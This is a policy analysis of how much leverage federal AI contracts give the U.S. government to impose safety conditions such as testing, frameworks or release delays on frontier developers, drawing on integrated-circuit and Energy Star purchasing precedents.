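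The Defense Department under Hegseth obtained broad rights of use from eight companies, while GSA dropped a similar term despite buying from many of the same suppliers. GSA had less to offer, since developers were charging it $1 or less per agency at the time. It also invited the whole industry to comment on a single text, whereas the Defense Department negotiated with developers separately and could offer the work to a competitor if one refused.

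### Security authorization

Security authorization probably takes developers more work than the other three conditions. Besides getting FedRAMP authorization, a developer may have to meet the Defense Department's own security levels for sensitive data. A company that supports classified projects also needs a facility clearance.

Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In June 2025, GSA and the Defense Department authorized Claude at FedRAMP High and at the department's Impact Levels 4 and 5, the highest levels for unclassified information. Anthropic started this work long before it knew how much agencies would buy.

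GSA's March draft, for example, would have required sellers to protect government data by keeping it apart from other customers' data, storing it only in approved places and logging every time a person looked at it. A developer can do all of this on separate servers without changing its commercial service.

Security reviewers examine the cloud service that runs a model much more closely than they examine the model's behavior. A service could meet strict data-protection standards and still run a model that explains how to make a weapon.

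### How a government-only version works

A developer can build a government version of a model without changing its commercial product because a trained model is a set of files that it can copy. The developer trains the model once and puts a copy of the weights on servers that meet federal security rules. At this point, the two copies would respond the same way. The developer then sets up the software around the federal copy, including the standing instructions the model receives and the filters that check requests. It can also write a separate usage policy for federal customers.

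If the federal copy still refuses requests that an agency considers legitimate, the developer can train that copy a little further without changing the original model.

Claude Gov differs from commercial Claude in its looser usage policy and its monitoring software, which records only a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals in 2025 because it was using the commercial version of Anthropic's model. The agency may need to ask about dangerous pathogens, and a commercial safeguard can't easily distinguish its scientists from someone planning an attack. Anthropic could address the agency's problem without loosening the safeguards for everyone else.

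A separate version can be much cheaper than a change to the main product. Suppose the separate version costs $30 million a year in engineers and servers. Changing the commercial model might drive away customers. If Anthropic lost 1% of its $80 billion in annualized revenue as a result, its gross profit would fall by about $680 million a year, over 20 times the cost of the separate version. That loss would exceed the roughly $600 million in yearly gross profit that its discounted civilian sales might bring in.

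The developer still needs enough federal sales to pay for the separate version. The money obligated under Anthropic's 2025 defense award would have covered only a small fraction of that cost, but Anthropic could spread the cost across its other government customers and the many more it hoped for.

Contract terms can require a seller to keep the government's version of a model separate from the public one. Under GSA's March draft, a seller that customized a model for an agency would have had to reserve that version for the government and get written permission before using the changes for anyone else. An agency could therefore have paid for safety improvements that the public version did not receive.

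### Safety conditions that a separate version can't meet

Developers can meet some safety conditions with a federal version too. For example, an agency can demand stricter filters or run its own tests on the product it buys. GSA's March draft would have required sellers to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days with a major new model before withdrawing the old one. During that time, federal users could have waited for their agency's test results while the developer sold the new model to everyone else.

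A safety framework is harder to confine to federal users. It explains which dangerous abilities a developer tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what the developer will do if it finds them. A framework that covered only the federal copy of a model would do very little good, because an attacker would use the commercial copy. Protecting only the federal copy's weights from theft would be similarly pointless, since a thief could steal the commercial weights and have nearly the same model.

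A requirement to test every model before releasing it to anyone also applies to the whole company. Its cost depends mostly on whether the tests delay the launch. Tests that a developer runs while preparing a launch might cost a few million dollars, but a two-month delay could cost Anthropic about $2 billion, on the assumptions used earlier.

To affect more than the federal copy of a model, an agency would have to write contract terms that cover the developer's conduct as well as the product. For example, a contract could require the developer to test any model built from the same weights before giving it to any customer. The developer could not comply by changing only the federal copy, so it would have to decide whether federal sales were worth changing its main business.

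Timing is another problem, because agencies often get new models after the public does. The June memorandum directed national security agencies to speed up their purchasing to close this gap. A condition that applies only once an agency buys a model may come after that model's commercial release, so it would have to cover the developer's next model to affect a release.

The memorandum also calls for making the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay". An agency that waited months for safety tests would go against that instruction and leave its own staff without the model in the meantime.

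### Whether any contract requires frontier safety testing

No published federal contract term requires a developer to test for catastrophic risks before releasing a model, or to publish a safety framework. Some classified contracts may have stricter terms, and the June memorandum provides for a classified annex.

A few of the published terms address safety to a limited extent. Agencies must request model cards, which often describe risks and how the developer reduced them, but the developer can send whatever it has already written. GSA's March draft mentioned documentation consistent with a federal risk management framework, but it also covered only existing documents. The final clause lets the government test a model for "safety", but the government must run the tests itself and can do so after the model's release. A developer that weakens its guardrails must tell the agency within a week.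 The agency can then stop using the model, but other customers keep the weakened version.

The June memorandum could lead to more demanding terms. It directs national security agencies to make sure the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Safety researchers work on the same problems, so money spent meeting such terms could produce techniques that also improve commercial models. However, the agencies' tests would apply to the versions the agencies use.

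Developers also let the government test their models under voluntary agreements separate from purchases. In August 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give its AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release. The June memorandum directs agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the companies' technology. The partnerships may include joint exercises in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

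A company could leave a voluntary arrangement without breaching a purchase contract, but it might be reluctant to leave if it hoped for federal sales. Some companies cooperate even when those sales are in doubt. Anthropic, for example, briefed officials on Mythos during its dispute with the government.

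## Earlier federal purchases: integrated circuits in the 1960s and Energy Star computers

Federal AI contracts have not visibly changed any commercial model, but federal purchases helped change two earlier computer products. In the early 1960s the government bought nearly every integrated circuit that American companies made, and its orders helped bring prices down to what private customers would pay. In 1993 the government bought only 5% to 10% of the country's computers, but it told agencies to choose ones that used little power when idle, and manufacturers were soon selling such computers to everyone.

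### The first buyers of integrated circuits

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines several transistors and other parts on one piece of silicon. Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed the first ones in 1958 and 1959, but private customers were skeptical. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided not to use them in its new 360 computers, according to Slomovic's *Anteing Up* (1988). Many early circuits also cost more than $100 each, which discouraged industrial and consumer uses, according to Electronics World's *Integrated circuit industry* (1965).

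The military and the space program had better reasons to pay that much. They needed electronics that were light and used little power, and they had long struggled with unreliable parts. A 1952 study found that 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working satisfactorily because of vacuum tube problems. Transistors were more reliable, but a large system had so many separate parts and connections that it still failed too often. An integrated circuit replaced many of those parts and connections.

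In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo moon program would use integrated circuits. Soon afterward the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile. Slomovic reproduces yearly sales figures compiled by John Tilton, who had to estimate the federal purchases for 1962 to 1964.

| Year | Total US sales | Federal purchases | Federal share |
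|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

The share may have fallen faster than this at first. A second set of figures in Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011) puts it at 55% in 1965. The two sets agree closely by the end of the decade, and in the second the share falls to 20% in 1974 and 10% in 1978.

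Federal purchases grew every year in the table. Between 1965 and 1968 they doubled, but sales to other customers rose about ninefold, from $22 million to $197 million.

### What Apollo and Minuteman changed

Apollo and Minuteman II placed orders for integrated circuits large enough to justify mass production. Apollo's guidance computers required 200,000 Fairchild circuits, according to the Computer History Museum. Texas Instruments won a contract in the fall of 1962 to develop 13 custom circuits for Minuteman II. By 1965, Minuteman II had overtaken Apollo as the largest user.

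Volume mattered because manufacturers learned to make the circuits more cheaply as they made more of them. Mowery cites Tilton's estimate that costs fell by 20% to 30% each time a company doubled the total number it had made. At that rate, a circuit that cost $100 to make would cost between $3 and $11 after ten doublings, which multiply that total by about a thousand. The government paid the high early prices, and private customers bought in large numbers once prices had fallen.

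Federal customers also improved the product. The Air Force set exacting requirements, and military users told manufacturers in detail how the circuits performed. The government paid manufacturers while work was still in progress, which reduced their risk.

The military also required its suppliers to arrange a "second source", another American company that could make an identical circuit, so that problems at one factory would not delay a missile. To comply, companies gave competitors their designs and enough knowledge of their production methods to copy the product. This spread expertise through the industry, which also benefited commercial buyers.

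The government deserves only part of the credit for integrated circuits. Jack Kilby built the first working one at Texas Instruments without federal funding, although the company knew the military was interested. Mowery compares the prospect of large military contracts to a prize that led the company to invest its own money. Slomovic thought telephone and computer companies would probably have needed integrated circuits eventually anyway, in which case federal money made the industry develop a few years sooner at most.

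### The government's leverage over chipmakers

In 1963 the government bought 94% of integrated circuits, so a company that refused to deal with it would have given up that share of the market. The company could still have sold transistors and other parts to private customers, but the government also bought 35% of all semiconductors that year. By the leverage test, an average manufacturer should therefore have accepted any condition that cost less than about a third of its profit.

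Slomovic found that manufacturers came to see the second-source rule as useful, even though it seems a large demand, since few companies willingly teach competitors to make their products. A new company could win customers by showing that a larger one would also supply its circuit, or earn money by making another company's circuit while it developed a market for its own. Chipmakers therefore accepted a condition on their conduct, but this doesn't show that the government could have imposed one they thought would hurt them.

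As the federal share fell, manufacturers became less willing to meet the military's requirements. Military chips had to work at extreme temperatures and withstand radiation. Suppliers also had to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service, usually much longer than a commercial product lasted. By the 1970s, chips built to military specifications were often less advanced than commercial ones.

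The Defense Department started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit program around 1980 to try to catch up. It planned to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years but spent nearly $900 million over ten. Mowery judges that the program failed to meet its objectives because the government had limited influence in a market dominated by commercial products. Slomovic, writing while the program was still under way, reported that it had met the technical goals of its first phase.

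Some of the most important chipmakers refused to take part. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices cited the risk of severe security restrictions as one reason. The program's rules could limit exports and the publication of research, and they might have kept off the market the commercial products that participating companies mainly hoped for. Commercial customers were by then buying about 90% of integrated circuits, so a manufacturer had good reason to turn down federal money with such restrictions.

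### How far the chip case applies to AI

The federal market for frontier AI resembles the market for chips in the late 1960s and 1970s, when private demand grew faster than federal demand. The government can spend more each year and still lose leverage. Anthropic's revenue from other customers grew about twelvefold in a year, so its public-sector sales could have quadrupled in 2026 and still shrunk as a share of its revenue.

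The early 1960s are a much poorer guide. The government was the first customer for integrated circuits, when private companies thought them too expensive or risky. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, already had billions of dollars in annualized revenue when the Defense Department made its 2025 awards. To match even the 37% share of 1968, the government would have to spend about $48 billion a year on the two companies, whose annualized revenue is roughly $130 billion. That is about seven times the $6.8 billion the department requested for applying AI in fiscal 2027, most of which would probably go to other suppliers.

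The government also wanted cheaper, more reliable chips, and these improvements made chips easier to sell to other customers. A safety condition that made AI models more reliable could also make them easier to sell. But a condition that delayed a model's release would reduce the developer's commercial sales, so chipmakers' response to Apollo is weak evidence of how AI developers would respond to a delay.

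### The Energy Star order

By the early 1990s, many office workers left their computers on overnight and at weekends. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created Energy Star, a voluntary label for computers and monitors that could each drop to 30 watts or less when idle. EPA (1992) announced the first eight partners in June 1992. They included IBM, Apple and Compaq and accounted for 35% of US sales of personal computers and workstations.

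On April 21, 1993, President Clinton signed Executive Order 12845, which gave agencies 180 days to ensure that all the computers, monitors and printers they bought met the Energy Star standard. The power-saving feature had to be switched on when the equipment shipped. An agency could make exceptions if compliant equipment was unavailable, cost significantly more or did not meet its needs (Clinton administration, 1993).

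Federal agencies bought about half a million personal computers a year, or 5% to 10% of the US total, according to *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market*, a report for the Electric Power Research Institute. They spent more than $3 billion a year on these computers and related equipment.

Manufacturers adopted the standard quickly, though estimates vary. EPA (1994) reported that more than 40% of personal computers and 85% of printers sold in the United States between July 1993 and June 1994 complied. *Efficiency Improvements in U.S. Office Equipment* (Koomey, Cramer and colleagues, 1995) put the 1994 shares lower, at 26% of computers and 50% of printers. By 1998, 70% to 80% of all office equipment sold in the country had the label, according to BuildingGreen's *Energy Star Programs*.

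### What compliance cost

Most manufacturers had to change very little. Feibus (1993) found in *Energy Star PCs Debut* that the first labeled computers differed from earlier ones mainly in minor software changes, fewer slots for add-in cards and the logo. Some computers already on sale used less than 30 watts when fully active. Feibus thought EPA had set an easy limit because manufacturers in a price war would have ignored a strict one.

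Monitors saved more energy, also at little cost. One early type needed several dollars of extra components, but a new industry standard soon let a computer switch its monitor to low power without materially raising the cost of either. Koomey and colleagues found no price difference between color monitors with and without the feature, and reported that manufacturers expected negligible added costs for both computers and monitors.

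These small costs explain how a customer with 5% to 10% of the market could influence all of it. Changing every machine to keep federal sales makes financial sense for a manufacturer only if the profit on those sales covers the cost of the change. If agencies buy 5% of its machines, it needs $20 of profit on each federal machine to pay for a $1 change to every machine. If they buy 10%, it needs $10. Agencies were spending about $6,000 per computer, including accessories. A profit of only $100 on each would have paid for a change costing $5 to $10 on every machine the manufacturer made.

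The manufacturer could instead have built a special model for agencies. Suppose it sold a million computers a year, 50,000 of them to the government. A change that added $1 to the cost of each computer would cost $1 million a year if made to all of them, but only $50,000 if made just to the federal ones. A single design would still be cheaper if designing, building and stocking a second model cost more than $950,000 a year. The single design might also win private customers who wanted lower electricity bills.

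### Whether federal purchasing caused the change

People who worked on energy efficiency for the government gave the order much of the credit for the label's adoption. Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues write in *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power* that manufacturers paid little attention to the label until Clinton signed the order, after which participation "skyrocketed". Manufacturers feared losing federal sales and expected other buyers to follow the government's lead. Two of the paper's authors worked for the federal program that promotes efficient purchasing, so they had an interest in this explanation. Koomey and colleagues more cautiously called the order "a major reason" for the rapid adoption.

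Manufacturers also appear to have had the technology to build the feature but lacked customers for it. Laptops already had low-power modes to save their batteries. Energy Star's *Product Retrospective* (2012) describes a major manufacturer that considered adding such modes to its main products until its marketing department told the developers not to bother. The order gave manufacturers a large customer that wanted these modes.

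But the label had begun to influence manufacturers before Clinton signed the order. The eight original partners had joined ten months earlier, and EPA had already planned for labeled products to appear by the middle of 1993. Manufacturers showed the first ones at the White House that June, two months after the order, so they had probably started developing them before he signed it. They may still have had federal sales in mind, because EPA said in 1992 that it was helping agencies buy efficient equipment.

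The difference in compliance between printers and computers also suggests that purchasing was only part of the cause. The same order covered both from the same date, but the compliance rate for printers was about twice that for computers in the first year. If the threat of losing federal sales had been the only influence, the two rates should have been closer. Probably either compliance was easier for printers or manufacturers replaced printer models sooner.

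The most plausible explanation combines all three causes. The label gave manufacturers a standard, existing technology made it cheap to meet, and the order gave them a reason to meet it sooner. Nobody can say how fast the label would have spread without federal purchasing, because no similar market without it exists for comparison.

President George W. Bush used the same method in 2001, when he told agencies to buy products that drew no more than one watt on standby, where available and practical. Harris and colleagues estimated that compliance typically cost manufacturers up to $1 a device, and they found no systematic difference in retail prices. They expected that after five years the policy would save about 230 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year in federal agencies and nearly 4,000 across all US consumers. On those figures, about 94% of the savings would come from products the government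 didn't buy.

### How far the Energy Star case applies to AI

Energy Star is the better precedent for a cheap safety condition, such as sharing test results. A developer can test a model once and give the results to every customer, much as a computer maker could use one design for all its buyers. If other customers don't react, a developer with a 1% federal share should accept a condition that costs less than about 1% of its profit. The limit for computer makers was higher, at 5% to 10%, but sharing test results would cost a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic well under 1%.

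The comparison with Energy Star computers fails for conditions that an AI developer can meet in a government-only version of its model. The developer can make that version by copying a trained model and changing the copy's settings, whereas a computer maker would have had to manufacture a separate computer for the government.

Clinton's order also relied on a standard that EPA had already agreed on with manufacturers, and anyone could check whether a computer met it by measuring how much power the computer used when idle. Whether an AI model is safe enough to release is much harder to measure. In June 2026 the White House was still asking officials to propose standard methods for testing national security systems.

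Manufacturers could meet even this simple standard without saving much energy. Koomey and colleagues noted in 1995 that only a small fraction of labeled computers and monitors shipped with power management switched on, though the order required this for federal purchases. EPA made it a condition of the label that October. Many years later, only about 25% of office desktop computers had power management enabled, compared with 95% of monitors, according to Energy Star. An AI developer could similarly meet a testing requirement by running the tests and ignoring the results, unless the contract also specified what it must do if a model failed.

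EPA made the standard stricter as the technology improved, eventually cutting the limit for computers and monitors from 30 watts to 2 or less. The same approach could work for AI testing if the tests become cheaper. An agency could begin with tests that developers already run and add harder ones later.

Agencies were less willing to enforce the standard when it kept them from buying the fastest computers. In May 1997 Intel introduced the Pentium II, a much more powerful processor that used so much energy that manufacturers struggled to meet the 30-watt limit. Many federal buyers bought computers with the new chip anyway, often without the required waiver, according to Nextgov's *Pentium IIs noncompliant with EPA regs* (1997). An agency that wanted a new AI model would be similarly tempted to ignore its own safety condition.

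## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Federal agencies probably supply about 1% or less of revenue at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent, Alphabet, and 7% to 9% at SpaceX, which owns xAI. These shares do little to explain how each company answered when the Defense Department asked to use its models for any lawful purpose.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Yearly federal revenue | Federal share | Valuation | Response to the "any lawful use" term |
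|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $68 billion (third quarter of 2026, times four) | $500 million (its forecast for all public-sector customers in 2026) | 0.7% (estimate) | $1.5 trillion (November 2026 offering) | Refused to give up two limits and lost most of its defense work |
| OpenAI | $50 billion (annualized, November 2026) | $524 million (generous estimate) | 1% (estimate) | $1.25 trillion (unfinished funding round) | Accepted, with three limits |
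| SpaceX/xAI | $58 billion (third quarter of 2026, times four) | $3.9 billion in 2025; up to $5.1 billion now (estimate) | 21% in 2025; 7% to 9% now (estimate) | $1.8 trillion (estimate) | Accepted a similar term |
| Google (Alphabet) | At least $400 billion (2025) | $870 million (incomplete estimate) | 0.2% (estimate) | Several trillion dollars (estimate) | Accepted, with two exclusions that may not be binding |

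The estimate of SpaceX's valuation comes from two figures that Gerut reported. Musk plans to give one share to each of about 72 million American children, at a cost of roughly $10.5 billion, which implies a price of $146 a share. Net income of $4.4 billion in the third quarter came to 35 cents a share, which implies about 12.6 billion shares.

### Why similar companies gave different answers

Anthropic and OpenAI earned similar shares of their revenue from the federal government and sold similar products, but Anthropic refused the department's term and OpenAI accepted it. If federal revenue had decided the outcome, Google would have had the best reason to refuse, because it had the smallest share to lose. Four companies are too few to establish a pattern. They also did not all decide under the same conditions, since Google agreed to classified work in April, after seeing what had happened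 to Anthropic.

The companies' bargaining positions also differed. OpenAI negotiated just as the department was losing its existing supplier, but by May the department had eight companies to choose from and less reason to make exceptions for any of them.

In the next dispute, who controls the company may matter more than its federal revenue. Under the structure described in Anthropic's amended registration statement, a company formed by Anthropic's seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, and a separate trust can elect most of the board. Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to make Anthropic settle with the government. Musk has similar power at SpaceX, but he could use it to protect either Grok or the launch business.

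None of the four developers is known to have retrained or delayed a commercial model to keep federal business, but the government is not known to have asked any of them to. The cases show how developers respond to demands about contracts and government versions of their models. How they would respond to a more burdensome demand, such as retraining or delaying a commercial model, has to be estimated.

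### The leverage test for Anthropic

Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would take 2.7 days to bring in the $500 million it expected from public-sector customers in a year. Considering only direct revenue, it is not worth Anthropic's while to meet a condition that costs it more than $500 million a year.

The next table places some possible conditions on this scale. It assumes that a major new model adds 30% to yearly sales, as in the first example of the leverage test, and converts staff and computing costs into sales at Anthropic's 85% gross margin. The costs of the first two conditions are guesses.

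| Condition | Cost to Anthropic | Equivalent in sales | Worth meeting for $500 million in revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | $2 million in staff time | 18 minutes | Yes |
| Give outside testers access to new models | $20 million in staff time and computing | 3 hours | Yes |
| Delay one major model by two weeks | $780 million in sales | 4.2 days | No |
| Delay one major model by two months | $3.4 billion in sales | 18 days | No |
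| Cut off all customers who break its rules | $3.4 billion to $4.8 billion in sales | 18 to 26 days | No |
| Withhold one major model for a year | $20.4 billion in sales | 110 days | No |

The answer would be the same even if the guesses for the first two conditions were far too low. Anthropic would do better by refusing only if giving testers access cost more than $425 million a year. A developer that already publishes a framework could promise to keep doing so at almost no cost, but the government would gain very little from the promise.

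Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, at least three times what Anthropic expected to earn from the public sector in the whole year. To estimate the cost of cutting off these customers, the table applies the same percentages to Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Anthropic could recover some of the loss by selling the freed computing power to others, but a government that wanted strict enforcement of Anthropic's rules would need to offer much more than its own business.

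A developer can restrict some of a model's abilities without withholding the whole model. Sacra notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 use the same underlying model, but Mythos has different safeguards and is open only to customers in trusted programs for cybersecurity and life sciences. An agency that asked Anthropic to restrict only the most dangerous abilities would be asking for something Anthropic already does, and the cost would be a small fraction of $20.4 billion.

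### How the result depends on the assumptions

The profit margin turns out to matter very little. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyzes private companies, estimated from data on computing that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter, roughly half the figure in the prospectus. A margin of 44% would reduce the gross profit on $500 million in public-sector sales from $425 million to $220 million. But it would reduce the profit on delayed sales by the same proportion, so the threshold would still be 2.7 days. (The earlier figure of $2 billion for a two-month delay assumed a 50% margin on the delayed sales. At 85%, the same delay would cost about $2.9 billion.)

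The margin does matter for conditions that require staff time, because staffing costs stay the same when the margin falls. But even if Anthropic kept only 15% of its public-sector revenue, matching its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter, it would have $75 million, almost four times the cost of the outside testers.

The value of the delayed model matters much more. If a developer expects a model to add *A* dollars a year in sales, a delay of *t* days loses *A* × *t*/365. Setting this equal to federal revenue, *F*, gives the longest delay that federal sales could pay for:

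*t* = 365 × *F*/*A*.

For Anthropic, with *F* at $500 million and *A* at $20.4 billion, the answer is nine days.

OpenAI's 2026 results give some idea of how much revenue a new model can add. OpenAI's growth picked up after it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June, according to its president, Greg Brockman (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Revenue rose from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, an increase equivalent to about $13 billion a year. If the model caused all of it, launching two weeks later would have cost OpenAI about $500 million in sales, nearly as much as the generous estimate of its yearly federal revenue. The model probably caused only part of the increase, because Brockman also credited OpenAI's productivity application and coding tools.

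OpenAI's big launches vary in how much revenue they add. After GPT-6.2 came out, annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion, and insiders told reporters that customers had not increased their spending, according to Landymore. Delaying that model by a month might have cost OpenAI very little, unless the launch prevented a decline. A developer has to accept or refuse a condition before it knows whether its next model will sell like GPT-5.6 Sol or like GPT-6.2.

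A delay may also postpone sales rather than lose them. A bank that plans to rebuild its software with a new model might wait two weeks and then spend the same amount. But Sacra found that usage-based charges supplied 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and someone who needs code written in March will not usually buy twice as much in April. A delay could even reduce sales of existing models, because many companies use both Claude and ChatGPT and move work between them as new releases change which is better.

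The table gives the longest delay that $500 million in federal sales could pay for under these assumptions.

| Yearly sales the model would add | Half the delayed sales come later | All the delayed sales are lost | Lost customers double the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.5 billion | 49 days | 24 days | 12 days |
| $13 billion | 28 days | 14 days | 7 days |
| $20.4 billion | 18 days | 9 days | 4 days |

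So a two-week delay could be worth accepting for a model of modest commercial value, but a delay of several months would not be under any of these assumptions.

The comparison also depends on how long each side's loss lasts. If refusing cost Anthropic three years of federal sales and the government wanted only one delay, the break-even delay would rise from nine days to 27. A condition that applied to every release would shorten it. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $71 billion between the end of 2025 and October 2026. If new models caused all that growth and each had come out two weeks late, Anthropic would have lost about $2.7 billion in sales. Its federal sales would have offset the loss from a delay of less than three days per model.

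Under the same 30% assumption, OpenAI's federal sales could cover the cost of a delay of about 13 days. Google's could cover about three weeks if the delay affected only its cloud business, and less if it also affected search. SpaceX could afford to delay Grok for more than five years to keep all its federal business, but only because that business is mostly rockets and satellites, which the government can't easily give up. If only the yearly maximum under xAI's 2025 defense award were at stake, SpaceX could afford a delay of about seven weeks.

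### What it would take to reach 5% and 10%

If a new model adds 30% to sales, a customer that supplies 5% of a developer's revenue can offset the sales lost to a delay of about two months, and one that supplies 10% can offset about four. The federal government supplies far less than 5% of revenue at every developer except SpaceX.

| Company | Yearly federal revenue now | Needed for 5% | Needed for 10% | Increase needed to reach 10% |
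|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $500 million | $3.4 billion | $6.8 billion | 14 times |
| OpenAI | $524 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | 10 times |
| SpaceX/xAI | $3.9 billion to $5.1 billion | $2.9 billion | $5.8 billion | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Google (Alphabet) | $870 million | $20 billion | $40 billion | 46 times |

The government would have to spend $5.9 billion a year on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to supply 5% of revenue at both companies. That is 87% of the $6.8 billion the Defense Department requested for applying AI in fiscal 2027, and the department also has to pay for its own software and for connecting models to military systems. Reaching 10% at both companies would take $11.8 billion. Most of the department's AI request is for data centers and computers that it would own, so even a large increase in the total request might bring the developers little revenue.

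The amount the government would have to spend to be a 10% customer also keeps rising. OpenAI had $13 billion in revenue in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), so the amount that year was $1.3 billion. It is now $5 billion. The increase is even greater at Anthropic, where the $500 million the company expected from the public sector in 2026 would have been 11% of its 2025 revenue.

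Slower industry growth would help the government only gradually. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in revenue grows by 50% a year, and the government wants to raise its share of that revenue from 1% to 5% in three years. Federal spending on that developer would have to rise from $500 million to $8.4 billion, growing by a factor of about 2.6 each year. Agencies have increased their use of AI quickly enough to make one such year believable, but three in a row would require more than the whole 2027 request for applying AI.

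Investors expect commercial sales to stay far ahead of federal sales. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need between $345 billion and $450 billion in revenue in 2030 to justify its May valuation of $965 billion. A 5% federal share would then be $17 billion to $23 billion a year. The head of Anthropic's public-sector business has forecast "multiple billions" from public-sector customers within five years. Even $5 billion would be only 1.1% to 1.4% of the revenue PitchBook calculated, and investors have since valued the company even higher.

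The federal share could also rise if other customers left. If OpenAI kept $524 million in federal sales while its total revenue fell to about $10 billion, the share would reach 5%. A developer that had lost four-fifths of its sales would be anxious to keep its remaining customers, but also desperate to release a better model.

### Whether federal terms spread to other customers

One argument for conditional contracts is that the government can set a standard that other buyers and sellers then adopt. Harris and colleagues made this argument about Energy Star. If they were right, a buyer with a small market share can have a large influence.

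The "any lawful use" term is the best evidence that a federal contract term can spread among AI developers. Eight companies accepted a version of it within four months of Hegseth's order. But the term governed the military's use of the models and loosened developers' restrictions, so its spread did not change what the companies sold to other customers.

A requirement to publish a safety framework or share test results would probably spread just as easily, because complying would take little effort. Once a developer has written a test report for one agency, it can send a copy to every bank that asks. A requirement to delay a release doesn't spread this way, because if OpenAI agreed to wait two months for federal testing, Google would gain from releasing its model in the meantime.

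OpenAI described its defense deal as "completely inconsequential" to its revenue, which supports the skeptics who think the government buys too little to have leverage. They are right that it buys too little to make developers accept delays, but it buys enough to make them accept conditions that cost little to meet. For Anthropic, even a 0.7% share of revenue is worth about 20 times the assumed cost of giving testers access.

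The government may also have more to offer a developer than its existing share of federal sales. If three developers split the federal market equally and two refuse a condition, the third could triple its federal sales by accepting. OpenAI's agreement in February shows that a competitor will sometimes do this. For a developer that now earns $500 million a year from agencies, tripling those sales would bring in an extra $1 billion a year, enough to pay for many tests. For Anthropic, however, the full $1.5 billion would equal about eight days of sales.

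### Whether a federal contract brings prestige

Government contracts may also help a developer win corporate customers who see such contracts as a sign of reliability. A developer might therefore accept a burdensome condition to protect its reputation, even if the contract paid very little. xAI, the smallest of the four developers when the Defense Department made its 2025 awards, probably had the most to gain from this endorsement.

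Anthropic's public offering is evidence that a large developer can do without federal business. The company initially planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Investors ended up buying 1,127 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), even though a court had upheld the company's exclusion from defense contracts two months earlier.

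Deutscher noted that some investors had doubted Anthropic could reach a $1.5 trillion valuation, and that one suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion. Their doubts may have had nothing to do with the government. But if losing federal approval did reduce Anthropic's value, the reduction was too small to stop the largest public offering in history.

Federal work can harm a company's reputation too. OpenAI lost some ChatGPT users over its military agreement, and Google lost some employees. A safety condition might avoid this harm or even improve a developer's reputation, since the developer could advertise that its models had passed the government's tests. That would be a good reason to accept testing, but the benefit would depend on customers trusting the tests.

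### Reaching contractors without new legislation

A contract condition can affect more than the companies that sell directly to agencies. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 2026, the Defense Department can keep a risky supplier out of its contractors' defense work as well as its own systems. A developer that sells mainly through Palantir or a cloud provider could therefore lose more than its direct federal contracts.

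Burke Kappler, a lawyer at the trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling undermines companies' freedom to set the terms of commercial contracts, and he expects it to create uncertainty for technology firms that want national security work. Intel's refusal to join a military chip program in the 1980s suggests that some suppliers would rather stay away than accept such risks. The objection is weaker against a narrow condition that an agency writes into a contract in advance, because a developer can read the terms and decide whether to sell. As noted earlier, the ruling may not cover a refusal to run safety tests anyway.

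Executive agencies can act faster than Congress, and none would need a new statute to add a testing requirement to its next contract. The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the rules on "unbiased" models about five months after the president ordered them. GSA took slightly longer to finalize its AI clause, even though it rewrote most of the draft.

The June 2026 export restrictions on Anthropic show that the government has other powers over developers that need no new legislation and depend less on its purchases. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) warned of a "chilling effect" and thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. No federal contract has yet given a developer as strong a reason to delay a model.

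### Whether the government would enforce its terms

Jessica Tillipman's warning that agencies' leverage "will not survive renewal" applies to safety conditions as well as prices. An agency that relies on a model will be reluctant to stop using it over a missed safety test, just as HHS was reluctant to give up Claude again in October 2026.

Agencies stopped using Claude within days of the president's order in February, but by April some wanted Mythos. Agencies would face the same temptation whenever a developer that had refused their conditions released the best model available.

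Agencies can reduce this problem by keeping several suppliers ready, as the Defense Department now does, but this helps only if at least one capable supplier accepts the condition. If every leading developer refused to delay its models, an agency that enforced the condition would have to use older models while private companies and foreign governments used the latest ones.

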